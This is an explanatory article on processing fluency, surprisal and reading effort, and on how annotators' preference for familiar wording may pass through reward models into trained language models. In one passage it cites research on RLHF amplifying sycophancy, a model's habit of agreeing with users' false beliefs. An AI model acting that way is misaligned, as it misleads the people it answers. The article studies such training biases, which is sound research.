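# Processing fluency, mere exposure and why familiar text seems better

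## Ease of processing and the task of comparing two responses

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person perceives, understands or recalls something. William James wrote about feelings of mental effort in 1890, and memory researchers began studying them systematically in the 1980s, as Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) recount in *Fluency shapes evaluations*. Two related lines of research concern the mere exposure effect, an increased liking for things a person has met repeatedly, and the illusory truth effect, a tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. All three have recently interested people who train language models, because that training relies on human readers to compare responses, and those readers may favour the response that is easier to process.

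Suppose an annotator, a person paid to compare a model's responses, reads two answers to the question "Why do my ears pop on a plane?" The first is: "As the plane climbs, the air pressure in the cabin drops. The air trapped behind your eardrums is still at the higher pressure, so it pushes outward until the tube that links the ear to the throat opens and lets some of it escape. That is the pop." The second is: "A climbing cabin thins its air. Behind each eardrum sits a pocket still at runway pressure, and it leans on the membrane until the canal running down to the throat gives way and vents a little. You hear the venting as a pop."

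An annotator has to pick the better of two answers, one familiar and one unusual. Both are correct and give the same steps in the same order at about the same length, so she has no factual reason to prefer either.

### Kinds of ease

Perceptual fluency is how easily a person takes in the form of a stimulus. A clear font or strong contrast increases it. The two ear answers appear on the same screen in the same type, so they hardly differ in perceptual fluency, but they would if one were printed in pale grey.

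The two phrasings differ in conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what something means. Most readers have read "the air pressure in the cabin drops", or something very like it, many times, but "thins its air" takes a moment to work out. Part of the difference is how predictable each word is. Researchers measure this as surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it.

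Retrieval fluency is the ease of bringing something to mind. *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making* (Unkelbach and Greifeneder, 2013) illustrates it with a task from Tversky and Kahneman (1973), who asked people whether more English words start with r or have r in third place. Words with r in third place are more common, but words that start with r presumably come to mind more easily. An annotator also relies on retrieval when she checks an answer against what she remembers about air pressure, or looks for a reason to prefer one answer.

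Psychologists differ a little over whether a person has to notice the ease. Unkelbach and Greifeneder define fluency as *experienced* ease, while Winkielman and colleagues also include ease that isn't felt. A badly worded recipe in a hard-to-read font is slow to read and feels slow. Recognising a familiar face is very fast but may produce no feeling of ease, and Winkielman and colleagues argue that such unfelt ease can still affect an evaluation. The wider definition suits the annotation task better. An annotator will probably notice if she has to read "thins its air" twice, but probably not if the phrase delays her by a fifth of a second. If that delay affects her choice anyway, she can't mention it when asked for her reasons.

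Psychologists say that ease of processing raises three judgments that could affect the annotator's choice. *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015) names liking and truth. The longer list in Unkelbach and Greifeneder includes people's ability, which for a written text means the author's competence. So the annotator might choose the familiar answer because she likes it more, believes it more readily, or imagines a more capable writer behind it. But ease doesn't always favor a response, since a reader may take it as evidence of a skilled writer "or a simpleton", as Winkielman and colleagues put it.

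An annotator can also have a good reason to choose the easier answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models with human judgments, includes a sample rating scale whose top mark is for a response that is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", so clarity is part of what the annotator has to judge. If the traveller with sore ears would also find the familiar answer easier to follow, an annotator who prefers it is doing her job. She makes a mistake when she treats ease as evidence of some other quality, for example by marking the familiar answer as more accurate because she found it easy to read.

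### How a choice becomes a score

Developers collect preference data, which records the responses people chose or rated higher, in two main ways. An annotator can score a single response, say from 1 to 5, or see two responses to the same prompt side by side and say which she prefers. Comparison is more common, according to Lambert, and the annotator usually also says how strong her preference is. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the annotator couldn't choose a tie.

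Most developers then record only which response won and discard the strength of the preference. Meta used that strength as a margin when it trained Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Developers who have only single ratings can pair the highest-rated response to a prompt with a lower-rated one.

An annotator who finds two answers equally good on an eight-point scale must still mark 4 or 5. When the ratings are converted to a binary choice, her slight preference counts as much as another annotator's complete conviction. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset that adds comparisons to responses that already had ratings, also includes written justifications for the choices. These can show the reasons annotators knew they had, but would not show the influence of ease they didn't notice.

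The resulting labels record annotators' opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against treating them like the answer key to a mathematics problem, since annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and the comparison may be ambiguous. A response can also win without being good, because the annotator only has to prefer it to the other one shown. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training, or a close relative of it, so the responses in a real pair may well be more alike than the two ear answers. Lambert shows a pair from ChatGPT that say nearly the same thing.

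A reward model turns these records into a score that training can use. The developer typically takes a language model and adds a small output layer, so that it returns one number, the reward $r$, for a prompt and a response. To connect rewards to choices, the usual recipe relies on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one response beating another is its share of their combined strength. With each strength written as $e^{r}$, the chance that people prefer response A to response B is

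$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the familiar answer has a reward of 1.4 and the unusual answer has a reward of 1.0, the gap is 0.4. The model then predicts that people will pick the familiar answer $1/(1 + e^{-0.4}) \approx 1/1.67 \approx 60\%$ of the time. Rewards of 11.4 and 11.0 would give the same prediction, because only the gap enters the formula.

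Fitting the reward model runs this calculation backwards. For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}.$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare the ear answers and 60 choose the familiar one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals 0.60, which requires a gap of $\ln(0.60/0.40)$, or about 0.405. With a 50–50 split, the best gap would be zero.

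If half the annotators prefer familiar wording and the other half prefer unusual wording just as strongly, the split is again 50–50, and the reward model learns nothing about phrasing from this pair. A preference that annotators share doesn't cancel out in this way. It also recurs across pairs on subjects as different as ears, tax law and poetry, so a reward model can learn it as a general feature of good responses. Researchers have proposed that annotators share a preference of this kind, called typicality bias. When responses are equally useful, annotators favour text to which a base model (one trained only to predict text) assigns a high probability.

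### Why a small leaning can grow

In the next stage, training shifts the language model towards responses with higher rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this step, in which the developer maximises reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

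$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

$\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes the model toward higher reward. Suppose a model would write the familiar and the unusual answer equally often before training, and the familiar answer's reward is higher by 0.405. Since $e^{0.405}$ is about 1.5, training changes the odds in favour of the familiar answer to $1.5^\beta$ to one. At $\beta = 1$ the trained model writes the familiar answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which annotators chose it. This rises to 88% at $\beta = 5$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$.

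Their subject is sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users' false beliefs, but this part of the derivation applies to any property of a response. It also shows that optimisation can amplify a bias already in the reward but doesn't create one. The size of the shift also depends on how much the model's behaviour varied to begin with, so a model that already wrote the familiar answer nearly every time would shift little.

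Some developers use the reward model without further training. They draw several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. If the ear answers tie on everything except phrasing, and familiar phrasing gets even a slightly higher reward, this method selects a familiar answer whenever one is drawn. If the model produces each phrasing half the time, four draws will include a familiar answer about 94% of the time.

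These cases are simplified, since practical training algorithms only approximate the exponential formula and real responses differ in far more than phrasing. The general pattern depends less on these simplifications than the particular numbers do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) concludes from earlier machine-learning research that flaws in a training signal can survive learning and grow stronger through optimisation.

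### Reading an effect size

The expected size of the leaning depends on how strong the psychological effects are. Psychologists often report this strength as the effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose readers rate how much they like some texts from 1 to 7. Easy texts average 4.5, hard texts average 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Then d is 0.3 divided by 1.5, or 0.2.

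A more intuitive measure is the chance that a score drawn at random from the easy group is higher than one drawn at random from the other group. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the difference between the two scores has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, measured in standard deviations of the original scores. The chance is therefore $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$.

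| Effect size d | Chance that a random case from the higher group exceeds one from the lower | Bradley-Terry reward gap with the same chance | Share of familiar answers after idealised training, from an even start, at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.23 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.57 | 94% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 0.92 | 99% |

Psychologists conventionally call these values small, medium and large. Even at the large value, a random member of the lower group outscores a random member of the higher group more than a quarter of the time, so no effect of these sizes holds for every individual judgment.

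The two right-hand columns need more caution than the chance column. They are based on the assumptions that ease alone decides the annotator's choice and that the effect is as large in her work as in the laboratory. Also, when the same people judge both kinds of item, some researchers calculate d by dividing by the standard deviation of people's *difference* scores instead of that of the scores themselves. The resulting d may be larger or smaller than the ordinary one, and the percentages in the table don't apply to it.

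### What the annotation task would have to supply

Much of the evidence on ease and repetition comes from experiments with nonsense words, faces and trivia statements. Participants often judge things they know nothing about, and the experimenter controls what they have seen before and how clearly they see it now. An effect found in these experiments influences an annotator only if the annotation task meets the conditions the effect depends on.

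Some of those conditions may not hold for the ear answers. The annotator has probably never seen either answer before, so any effect of repetition would have to come from stock phrases she has met elsewhere. She may already know why ears pop, or she may look it up. Her employer may have told her to ignore style. But she sees the two answers side by side, which gives her an immediate contrast in how easily they read, and she may have only a minute before the next pair. It is therefore unclear which effects of ease and familiarity would still operate here, whether each would favour the familiar answer, and by how much.

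## Predictable wording and reading effort

The two answers about popping ears differ mainly in how predictable their words are, and surprisal puts a number on that difference. For a word $w_t$ that follows the words $w_{<t}$, it is

$$s(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

With a base-2 logarithm, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, use the sentence opening "The children went outside to". When researchers ask people to continue it, over 90% write "play" first. If the probability of "play" is 0.9, its surprisal is $-\log_2 0.9$, or about 0.15 bits. If the probability of "argue" is 0.001, its surprisal is $-\log_2 0.001$, or about 9.97 bits, 9.8 bits more than for "play".

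The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and dividing the sum by the number of words $N$ gives an average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\log_2 p(w_1,\dots,w_N) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} s(w_t).$$

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so researchers call this average the per-token log-likelihood. It is the mean surprisal with the sign reversed. Four tokens with surprisals of 2, 3, 1 and 10 bits have a mean of 4, so their log-likelihood is −4 bits per token. Another common measure, perplexity, is 2 raised to the mean surprisal, here 16. Averaging keeps a long answer from scoring worse merely for being long. But four tokens of 4 bits each would get the same score as the uneven passage, even though none of them stands out. Whether the difference matters to a reader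 depends on how reading effort grows with surprisal.

### Why an unexpected word should take longer

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed surprisal as a measure of the effort each word takes to read. In Hale's model, a reader keeps open every grammatical analysis that fits the words so far, and each new word eliminates some. The effort increases with the total probability of the eliminated analyses.

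Hale's main example is "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most people assume that the horse is racing and expect the sentence to end at "barn". Then "fell" forces them to accept a different reading, in which someone raced the horse past the barn and the horse fell. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence. In the sample of text Hale used to set his probabilities, noun phrases with a clause attached in this way were about seven times rarer than simple ones. His grammar assigns "fell" a surprisal of 5.9 bits, while no earlier word exceeds 1 bit.

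Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, derived the same formula in a different way. In his model, a reader assigns probabilities to the possible analyses of a sentence, and a word is difficult to the extent that it changes those probabilities. For example, if the analyses that predicted the next word had a combined probability of one quarter, only those analyses remain once the word appears. Their probabilities must again add up to one, so each becomes four times as probable. The size of this change is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. The word had a probability of one quarter, so its surprisal is also 2 bits.

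A simpler theory is that readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. Average reading time would then fall linearly as the word's probability rises. A word with a probability of 0.001 should take practically as long as one with a probability of 0.0001, because readers would almost never guess either. In surprisal theory, the rarer word has 3.3 bits more surprisal, so the difference in reading time should be as large as that between words with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01.

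Smith and Levy give another reason, which doesn't depend on grammar, to expect reading time to vary with the logarithm of a word's probability. Suppose people process "candy" in two pieces, "can-" and "-dy". The word's probability is the product of the pieces' probabilities, but its processing time is the sum of their times. A logarithm fits this pattern because it turns multiplication into addition. Smith and Levy show that if readers process each word in enough small pieces, the time for the whole word is close to a logarithmic function of its probability under a wide range of assumptions about the pieces.

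### Milliseconds per bit

Smith and Levy compared these predictions with two sets of reading times. For the Dundee corpus, ten English speakers had each read about 51,500 words of British newspaper text while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. From this corpus, Smith and Levy used first-pass gaze duration, the time a reader's eyes spend on a word before leaving it for the first time. They also collected self-paced reading times from 35 students, who read short passages of American English by pressing a button to reveal each new word. They estimated each word's probability mainly from the two words before it, and controlled for its length, frequency and position in the text.

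Reading time rose steadily with surprisal, across words ranging from nearly certain to one-in-a-million. In eye tracking, the delay fell on the unexpected word and the one after it. In self-paced reading, it began at the following word and lasted for two more, but the total delay was nearly identical across the two methods. Nine of the ten people who read newspaper text showed the effect individually.

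Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, looked for the same effect outside English. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language read twelve encyclopedia-style articles, with the same content across languages as varied as Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Surprisal improved the prediction of gaze durations in all eleven languages. Each bit of surprisal added between 2 and 4 milliseconds at the word itself and up to 2 at the next word. Wilcox and colleagues report 3.75 milliseconds per bit for Smith and Levy's English data. At that rate, "argue" would take about 37 milliseconds longer to read than "play".

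The effect is consistent but explains only a small part of the variation in reading times. Adding surprisal from a multilingual model improved the log-likelihood of gaze durations in new data by 0.012 to 0.040 per word. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, surprisal explained about 2% to 8% of the variance that word length and frequency had left unexplained. The share was this small even though the researchers had averaged each word's reading time over many people, which removes much of the noise in a single annotator's reading.

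Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the shape of the curve on six English data sets totalling over 2.2 million data points. They fitted several curves and scored each on held-back data. A straight line in surprisal fitted better than a straight line in probability, and better than curves that grew more or less steeply with surprisal. A flexible model that could take any shape did no better than the straight line in surprisal. An earlier experiment with specially written sentences had supported the guessing theory, but when Shain and colleagues reanalysed its data with probabilities from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the logarithm fitted better.

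Not all the evidence supports this, however. A curve that steepens for very surprising words fitted one large set of self-paced reading data better, and similar curves often fitted about equally well.

If reading time increases linearly with surprisal, every bit adds the same delay. The uneven passage, with surprisals of 2, 3, 1 and 10 bits, then causes as much total delay as the passage with 4 bits throughout. The average log-likelihood per token, multiplied by the length, is therefore enough to predict the total delay.

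Suppose the unusual ear answer averages two bits more per word than the familiar one. Over about 45 words, that adds 90 bits, or roughly a third of a second at 3.75 milliseconds per bit. An annotator who spends a quarter of a second on each word takes about eleven seconds to read the answer, so the extra time is about 3%. This estimate leaves out rereading, because first-pass duration only includes time before the eyes first leave a word. If the annotator goes back over "thins its air", she could easily lose more time on that phrase than its surprisal would predict.

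### Larger models are worse at predicting reading times

Language models can estimate readers' expectations well. For one of the data sets in Shain and colleagues' study, people had tried to guess every word of the text. GPT-2's probabilities predicted reading times at least as well as those guesses did. But the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted them better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and is much better at predicting text.

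In earlier tests with small models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse in 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the Dundee data and self-paced reading times from 181 people who read short stories. In every family, the smallest model fitted the reading times best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size.

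The errors were concentrated in names, other nouns and adjectives. After "Elvis", a language model can easily predict "Presley", but people take longer to process a name than a common noun such as "singer". Surprisal for these kinds of words was typically more than 2 bits lower in the largest model than in the smallest. Oh and Schuler argue that large models learn to predict rare words because they are trained on far more text than any person reads.

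An answer about popping ears could mention the Eustachian tube. A large model would assign "tube" a probability close to 1 after "Eustachian", and it might assign "Eustachian" itself a fairly high probability in that answer. An annotator who has never seen the term will probably slow down, so the answer would be harder for her to read than its log-likelihood suggests.

The amount of training matters as well as the size of the model. Oh (2023) found in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. The Pythia models, a family of research models, were trained on 300 billion tokens.

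Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tried to explain this misfit. Large models may have already seen the test passages in training, and Shain and colleagues thought this plausible for GPT-3. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects this data leakage as the cause. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports the misfit in brain scans too.

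Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading time depends mainly on very local word statistics, such as bigram probability, the chance of a word given only the one before it. They calculated such probabilities from word counts in six large text collections and compared them with eye-tracking data from 470 people who had read 55 short passages. For most measures of reading time, the strongest correlations were with a word's overall frequency and its bigram probability. Correlations were progressively weaker for probabilities that used more of the preceding text.

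Michaelov and Levy then followed the Pythia models through training. The models' surprisal generally correlated best with reading times when it most resembled surprisal from these simple counts. They suggest that readers don't have time to use the full context, because on average readers leave a word in under 250 milliseconds and must begin planning the eye movement well before that. This is a correlation in ordinary, coherent text, and they accept that more distant words also affect reading. But their explanation would account for why earlier researchers found that word frequency helped to predict reading times even after accounting for a language model's surprisal. In the unusual ear answer, "membrane" could slow a reader because it is uncommon, even if the earlier mention of an eardrum makes it easy for a large model to predict.

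*Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) adjusted language models to better predict reading times and found that the models became worse at predicting the next word. This supports the view that the two goals conflict beyond a certain point. The cause of the conflict is unsettled. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, lists several competing explanations and raises the possibility that the pattern differs between genres.

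### Instruction tuning and difficult sentences

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found that further training on instructions or human preferences did not generally make a base model's probabilities better predictors of human reading times. They examined 26 models, including several base models alongside their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning somewhat improved the fit for Falcon models but tended to worsen it for LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. In 32 of 34 comparisons, the tuned model fit reading times less well than would be expected of a base model with equal perplexity.

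Tuning also changes how well a model predicts ordinary writing. For the smallest LLaMA-2 model, perplexity on the Dundee newspaper text rose from 76 to 153, or about one extra bit per word. Kuribayashi and colleagues tried to improve the fit with prompts, such as an instruction to complete the sentence with simple grammar. Some prompts helped, but small base models still did better. Asking a tuned model directly how difficult the text was worked less well than using its probabilities. These results favour using a base model to estimate an annotator's reading effort, as researchers do when they estimate typicality bias.

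Even a base model poorly predicts reading times for the sentences that first motivated surprisal theory. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, the 5.9 bits that Hale calculated for "fell" would delay a reader by only 22 milliseconds. Readers who have to go back to the start of the sentence need far longer. Oh and Schuler cite two studies in which surprisal from neural language models severely underpredicted the delay in garden-path sentences. In another study, GPT-2 failed to predict the slowdown at the main verb of deeply embedded sentences, where one clause sits inside another.

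*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual way to test whether surprisal accounts for all the difficulty of garden-path sentences. Researchers estimate how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, then apply that rate to garden-path sentences. If surprisal did account for all the difficulty, the same rate would work for both. The paper investigates whether the gap between predicted and actual reading times arises because people and models keep different numbers of analyses open at once.

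Shain and colleagues defend surprisal as an important influence on reading time, but accept that there are others, including repetition, word frequency and the distance between related words. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) disputes surprisal's theoretical status.

A polished model response seldom contains anything as awkward as the horse sentence, but legal and technical answers often have long sentences with nested clauses. Each word may be fairly predictable to a model even when the sentence is hard for a person to follow, so the log-likelihood could look ordinary.

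### From reading time to felt ease

All of this evidence relates a model's probabilities to reading time, not to how easy the text feels to read. An annotator may linger over an answer because it interests her or because she is checking a claim, and she may race through a difficult answer without understanding it. If unusual wording adds a third of a second spread over eleven seconds of reading, she may not notice the delay.

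Shain and colleagues describe the relationship between measures taken during reading and judgments made afterwards as poorly understood. They cite earlier work by Meister and colleagues that used both reading times and people's judgments of how acceptable a sentence is. The judgments gave stronger evidence that very surprising words do disproportionate harm, while the evidence from reading times was more mixed. If annotators' judgments follow the same pattern, the passage with surprisals of 2, 3, 1 and 10 bits would seem worse than the one with 4 bits throughout because of its single 10-bit word, even though both have the same average log-likelihood per token.

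Acceptability judgments are closer to an annotator's task than reading times are, but they don't measure whether people like a response, believe it or think it a good answer. To test whether predictable wording makes responses easier to read and whether that ease raises their ratings, researchers would need surprisal, reading times, reports of felt ease and quality ratings for the same responses. Without those, a correlation between log-likelihood and annotators' choices doesn't show whether ease of reading affected the choices.

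When two answers have the same content, a large difference in their log-likelihoods under a base model is reasonable evidence about which one most people would read faster. A small difference is much weaker evidence, particularly if the answers contain names, technical terms or nested clauses, or if the annotators are reading in a second language. Differences of either size are a less reliable guide to how easy the answers feel to read.

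A large model's predictions also draw on extensive knowledge of many subjects, so a response may get a high log-likelihood partly because it contains the facts one would expect in a good answer. Annotators who choose it may be rewarding those facts rather than the easy wording. Researchers could test this by scoring the same responses with a small base model or with bigram counts, both of which fit reading times better than a large model does. If annotators' choices followed these scores more closely than the large model's, ease of reading would become a more plausible explanation for typicality bias.

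## How ease turns into a judgment of quality

Predictable wording may make an answer slightly faster to read, but a further process has to turn that ease into a judgment about which answer is better. Unkelbach and Greifeneder divide this process into three steps that follow reading. A person experiences the ease, attributes it to a cause, and interprets what it means for the judgment.

Their model builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work on how people judge things they can't observe directly, such as distance. The image on the retina is flat, so people infer distance from cues. Overlap is a perfect cue, because a nearer object hides part of a farther one. Texture is less reliable. Distant surfaces usually look finer, but other things affect texture too. An annotator who can't check an answer's accuracy also has to rely on cues, such as how easily the answer reads and how well it fits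 what she knows about air pressure.

Unkelbach and Greifeneder reserve the word "bias" for cases in which the weight a person gives a cue doesn't match how strongly the cue correlates with the truth. If answers that are easy to read are slightly more accurate on average, an annotator who gives ease slight weight is reasoning well. She is biased if she gives it more weight than that.

People notice ease roughly as they notice hunger. They can't perceive their blood sugar, but the body monitors it and makes them hungry when it is low. *Processing Fluency as the Source of Experiences* (2002) describes how speed at several stages of perception combines into a single feeling of ease. If so, an annotator can't tell from the feeling alone whether it came from crisp type, common words or a clear argument. She might blame slow reading on the answer, a noisy room or a headache. If she blames the answer,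 she still has to decide whether the writer was clumsy or the subject is hard.

Psychologists disagree about how ease of processing leads to a judgment of quality. Some think ease is pleasant in itself, some think it is a neutral experience that people have to explain, and others emphasise what people have learned to infer from it.

### Is ease pleasant?

Winkielman, Schwarz, Fazendeiro and Reber (2003), in *The hedonic marking of processing fluency*, proposed that easy processing feels mildly pleasant, and that this feeling makes evaluations more favourable. Ease might feel pleasant because it can mean that a person is succeeding in making sense of something, already has the knowledge to deal with it, or has encountered something familiar and therefore probably harmless. According to feelings-as-information theory, which Schwarz and colleagues (2020) use to explain such effects, people treat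 a feeling like this as evidence about whatever they are judging.

*Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three experiments that made pictures easier to process without repeating them. The researchers increased the contrast, showed the pictures for longer, or first flashed a matching image. In each case, people rated the easier pictures as prettier or more likable. In an earlier experiment by Whittlesea, people pronounced "boat" faster than "lamp" after the words "stormy seas tossed the", and also judged it more pleasant. But they may have been reacting to how well the whole sentence fitted together, which would also be a problem in an experiment with the ear answers.

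Ratings can't show whether people felt anything, so Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, measured electrical activity in facial muscles, which can reveal reactions too small to see. Activity tends to increase with positive feelings in the cheek muscle that raises the corners of the mouth, and with negative feelings in the brow muscle that produces a frown.

In the first of two studies, 16 students looked at drawings of everyday objects, such as a horse or an airplane, partly obscured by dots. Just before each drawing, a degraded outline appeared for about 16 milliseconds. The outline either matched the drawing, which made the drawing easier to recognise, or came from a different object. None of the students noticed the outlines. Half rated only their positive reactions, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the other half only their negative reactions.

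Among students who rated their positive reactions, ratings averaged 2.46 for the easier drawings and 2.19 for the harder ones. Their cheek muscles were also more active after the easier drawings. Among students who rated their negative reactions, ease affected neither the ratings nor muscle activity. In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for 300 to 900 milliseconds. Longer presentation increased liking and cheek activity, while brow activity didn't change significantly. In both studies, the cheek response appeared only in the first two seconds after the drawing disappeared. This was long before the students gave their ratings, so the response probably wasn't a by-product of choosing a rating.

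These results support hedonic marking, but the samples were very small. The cheek effect in the first study came from eight people. The students who focused on negative reactions showed no such response to the same drawings, and Winkielman and Cacioppo suggest that the response may occur only when people are monitoring their feelings.

In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a larger group with material closer to what an annotator reads. Seventy-five students at Heidelberg first sorted trivia statements by subject, such as biology or geography. One statement was "An ostrich's eyes are bigger than its brain." Ten minutes later they judged 30 of these statements and 30 new ones as true or false, and a week later they did the same with different old and new statements. Sensors recorded activity in their cheeks, brows and foreheads.

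After ten minutes, repeated statements produced less frowning than new ones. Brow activity was lower by 0.23 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a fifth. The forehead muscle that raises the eyebrows and reacts to novelty was also less active. The odds that students judged a statement true were 2.5 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones. After a week the odds were still 1.4 times as high, but repetition no longer had a detectable effect on any of the three muscles measured.

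Stump and colleagues interpret the relaxed brow as a sign of both more positive feeling and less mental effort. The two are hard to separate because people also frown when they concentrate. More cheek activity would have helped, but it was slightly lower for repeated statements, a difference that could have been chance. Winkielman and Cacioppo had found more cheek activity and no change in the brow. They argued that their result reflected pleasure because lower effort would have relaxed the brow. By that reasoning, the relaxed brow that Stump and colleagues found could largely reflect lower effort. Stump and colleagues reply that other research has found the brow to be a more consistent indicator of feeling than the cheek.

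Brow activity accounted for little of repetition's effect on belief. Students were less likely to call a statement true when they frowned more, whether or not it was repeated. But when Stump and colleagues added muscle activity to their statistical model, the coefficient for repetition fell only from 0.924 to 0.899, about 3%. Facial sensors measure feelings imperfectly, so the true contribution of feeling may be larger. Still, a week later people believed repeated statements more than new ones, even though their faces no longer reacted differently to the two. Some other process probably contributes to judgments of truth, even if pleasure explains much of liking.

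The facial recordings also changed more over the week for new statements than for repeated ones. Stump and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the muscles respond to difficulty more than to ease. If the same is true of annotators, the unusual ear answer would lose support because "thins its air" mildly annoys them, while the familiar answer would give them no particular pleasure.

### Ease as something to explain

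In misattribution theories, people attribute ease to the wrong cause, and the ease need not be pleasant. In research by Larry Jacoby and colleagues in the 1980s, people mistook unknown names they had recently read for famous ones. The names came to mind easily because people had seen them before, but they took the ease as a sign of fame. Bornstein and D'Agostino applied the same idea to the mere exposure effect in 1994. In their account, which Winkielman and Cacioppo quote, people look for "the most parsimonious and reasonable explanation" of the ease. If an experimenter has just asked how much they like a shape, liking is an obvious explanation.

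If ease is neutral, as this theory holds, it should strengthen whatever judgment a person is asked to make, including a negative one. People asked how much they dislike a familiar shape should report more dislike than people asked about an unfamiliar one. Some evidence supports this prediction for judgments without an emotional side, since earlier exposure can make a stimulus seem either brighter or darker, depending on the question. But when researchers asked about disliking, repetition didn't increase it.

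Defenders of misattribution replied that disliking is awkward to rate, so people may have rated liking instead and reversed the number. Winkielman and Cacioppo asked separately about positive and negative reactions, partly to avoid this problem, and found an effect only on the positive ones. Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, got the same result with banner advertisements that appeared above an article students were reading. On a nine-point scale, average positive reactions to a camera advertisement rose from 3.91 without exposure to 5.11 after 20 exposures, while negative reactions hardly changed.

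Their second experiment compared the theories more directly. In it, 304 students read the article while soft meditation music played through headphones. Some never saw the advertisement and others saw it five times. Before the students rated it, the experimenters told one group that the music might make information easier to process and that they should ignore that sense of ease. They told a second group that the music might give them feelings and that they should ignore those. They warned a third group only that the music might influence their judgments, and they gave a fourth group no instruction. The averages below are for liking, on a nine-point scale.

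| What students learned about the music | Liking with no exposure | Liking after five exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.75 | 5.92 |
| It might influence judgments | 4.76 | 5.77 |
| It might make information easier to process | 4.81 | 4.72 |
| It might produce feelings | 4.83 | 4.74 |

The instruction about ease and the instruction about feelings each removed the effect. Only the first should have done so if people inferred liking from neutral ease, and only the second if they inferred it from a pleasant feeling. Fang and colleagues conclude that ease produces a spontaneous pleasant reaction, which influences how people interpret the ease. This conclusion combines parts of both theories and rules out only the version of misattribution in which feelings play no role.

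The conclusion assumes that the students could separate ease from feelings. A student told to ignore how easily things come to mind may well ignore the pleasantness too. The instruction about ease also changed how much ease students reported. Without instructions, average reported ease rose from 3.22 to 3.98 after five exposures, but with the instruction about ease it fell from 3.10 to 2.82. The experiment is stronger evidence that people can correct for a feeling when they have a specific explanation for it than evidence of what the feeling consists of.

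### Beliefs about what ease means

A person's beliefs can change the direction of the effect. Winkielman and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Winkielman and Schwarz asked people to recall either four events from childhood, which is easy, or twelve, which is hard. The researchers told some participants that people find it hard to remember a childhood in which nothing bad happened. In this group, those who recalled twelve events rated their childhoods more positively than those who recalled four. The researchers told other participants that difficulty meant something bad must have happened, and for them the result reversed. Psychologists call such beliefs naive theories, meaning ordinary people's ideas about how the mind works.

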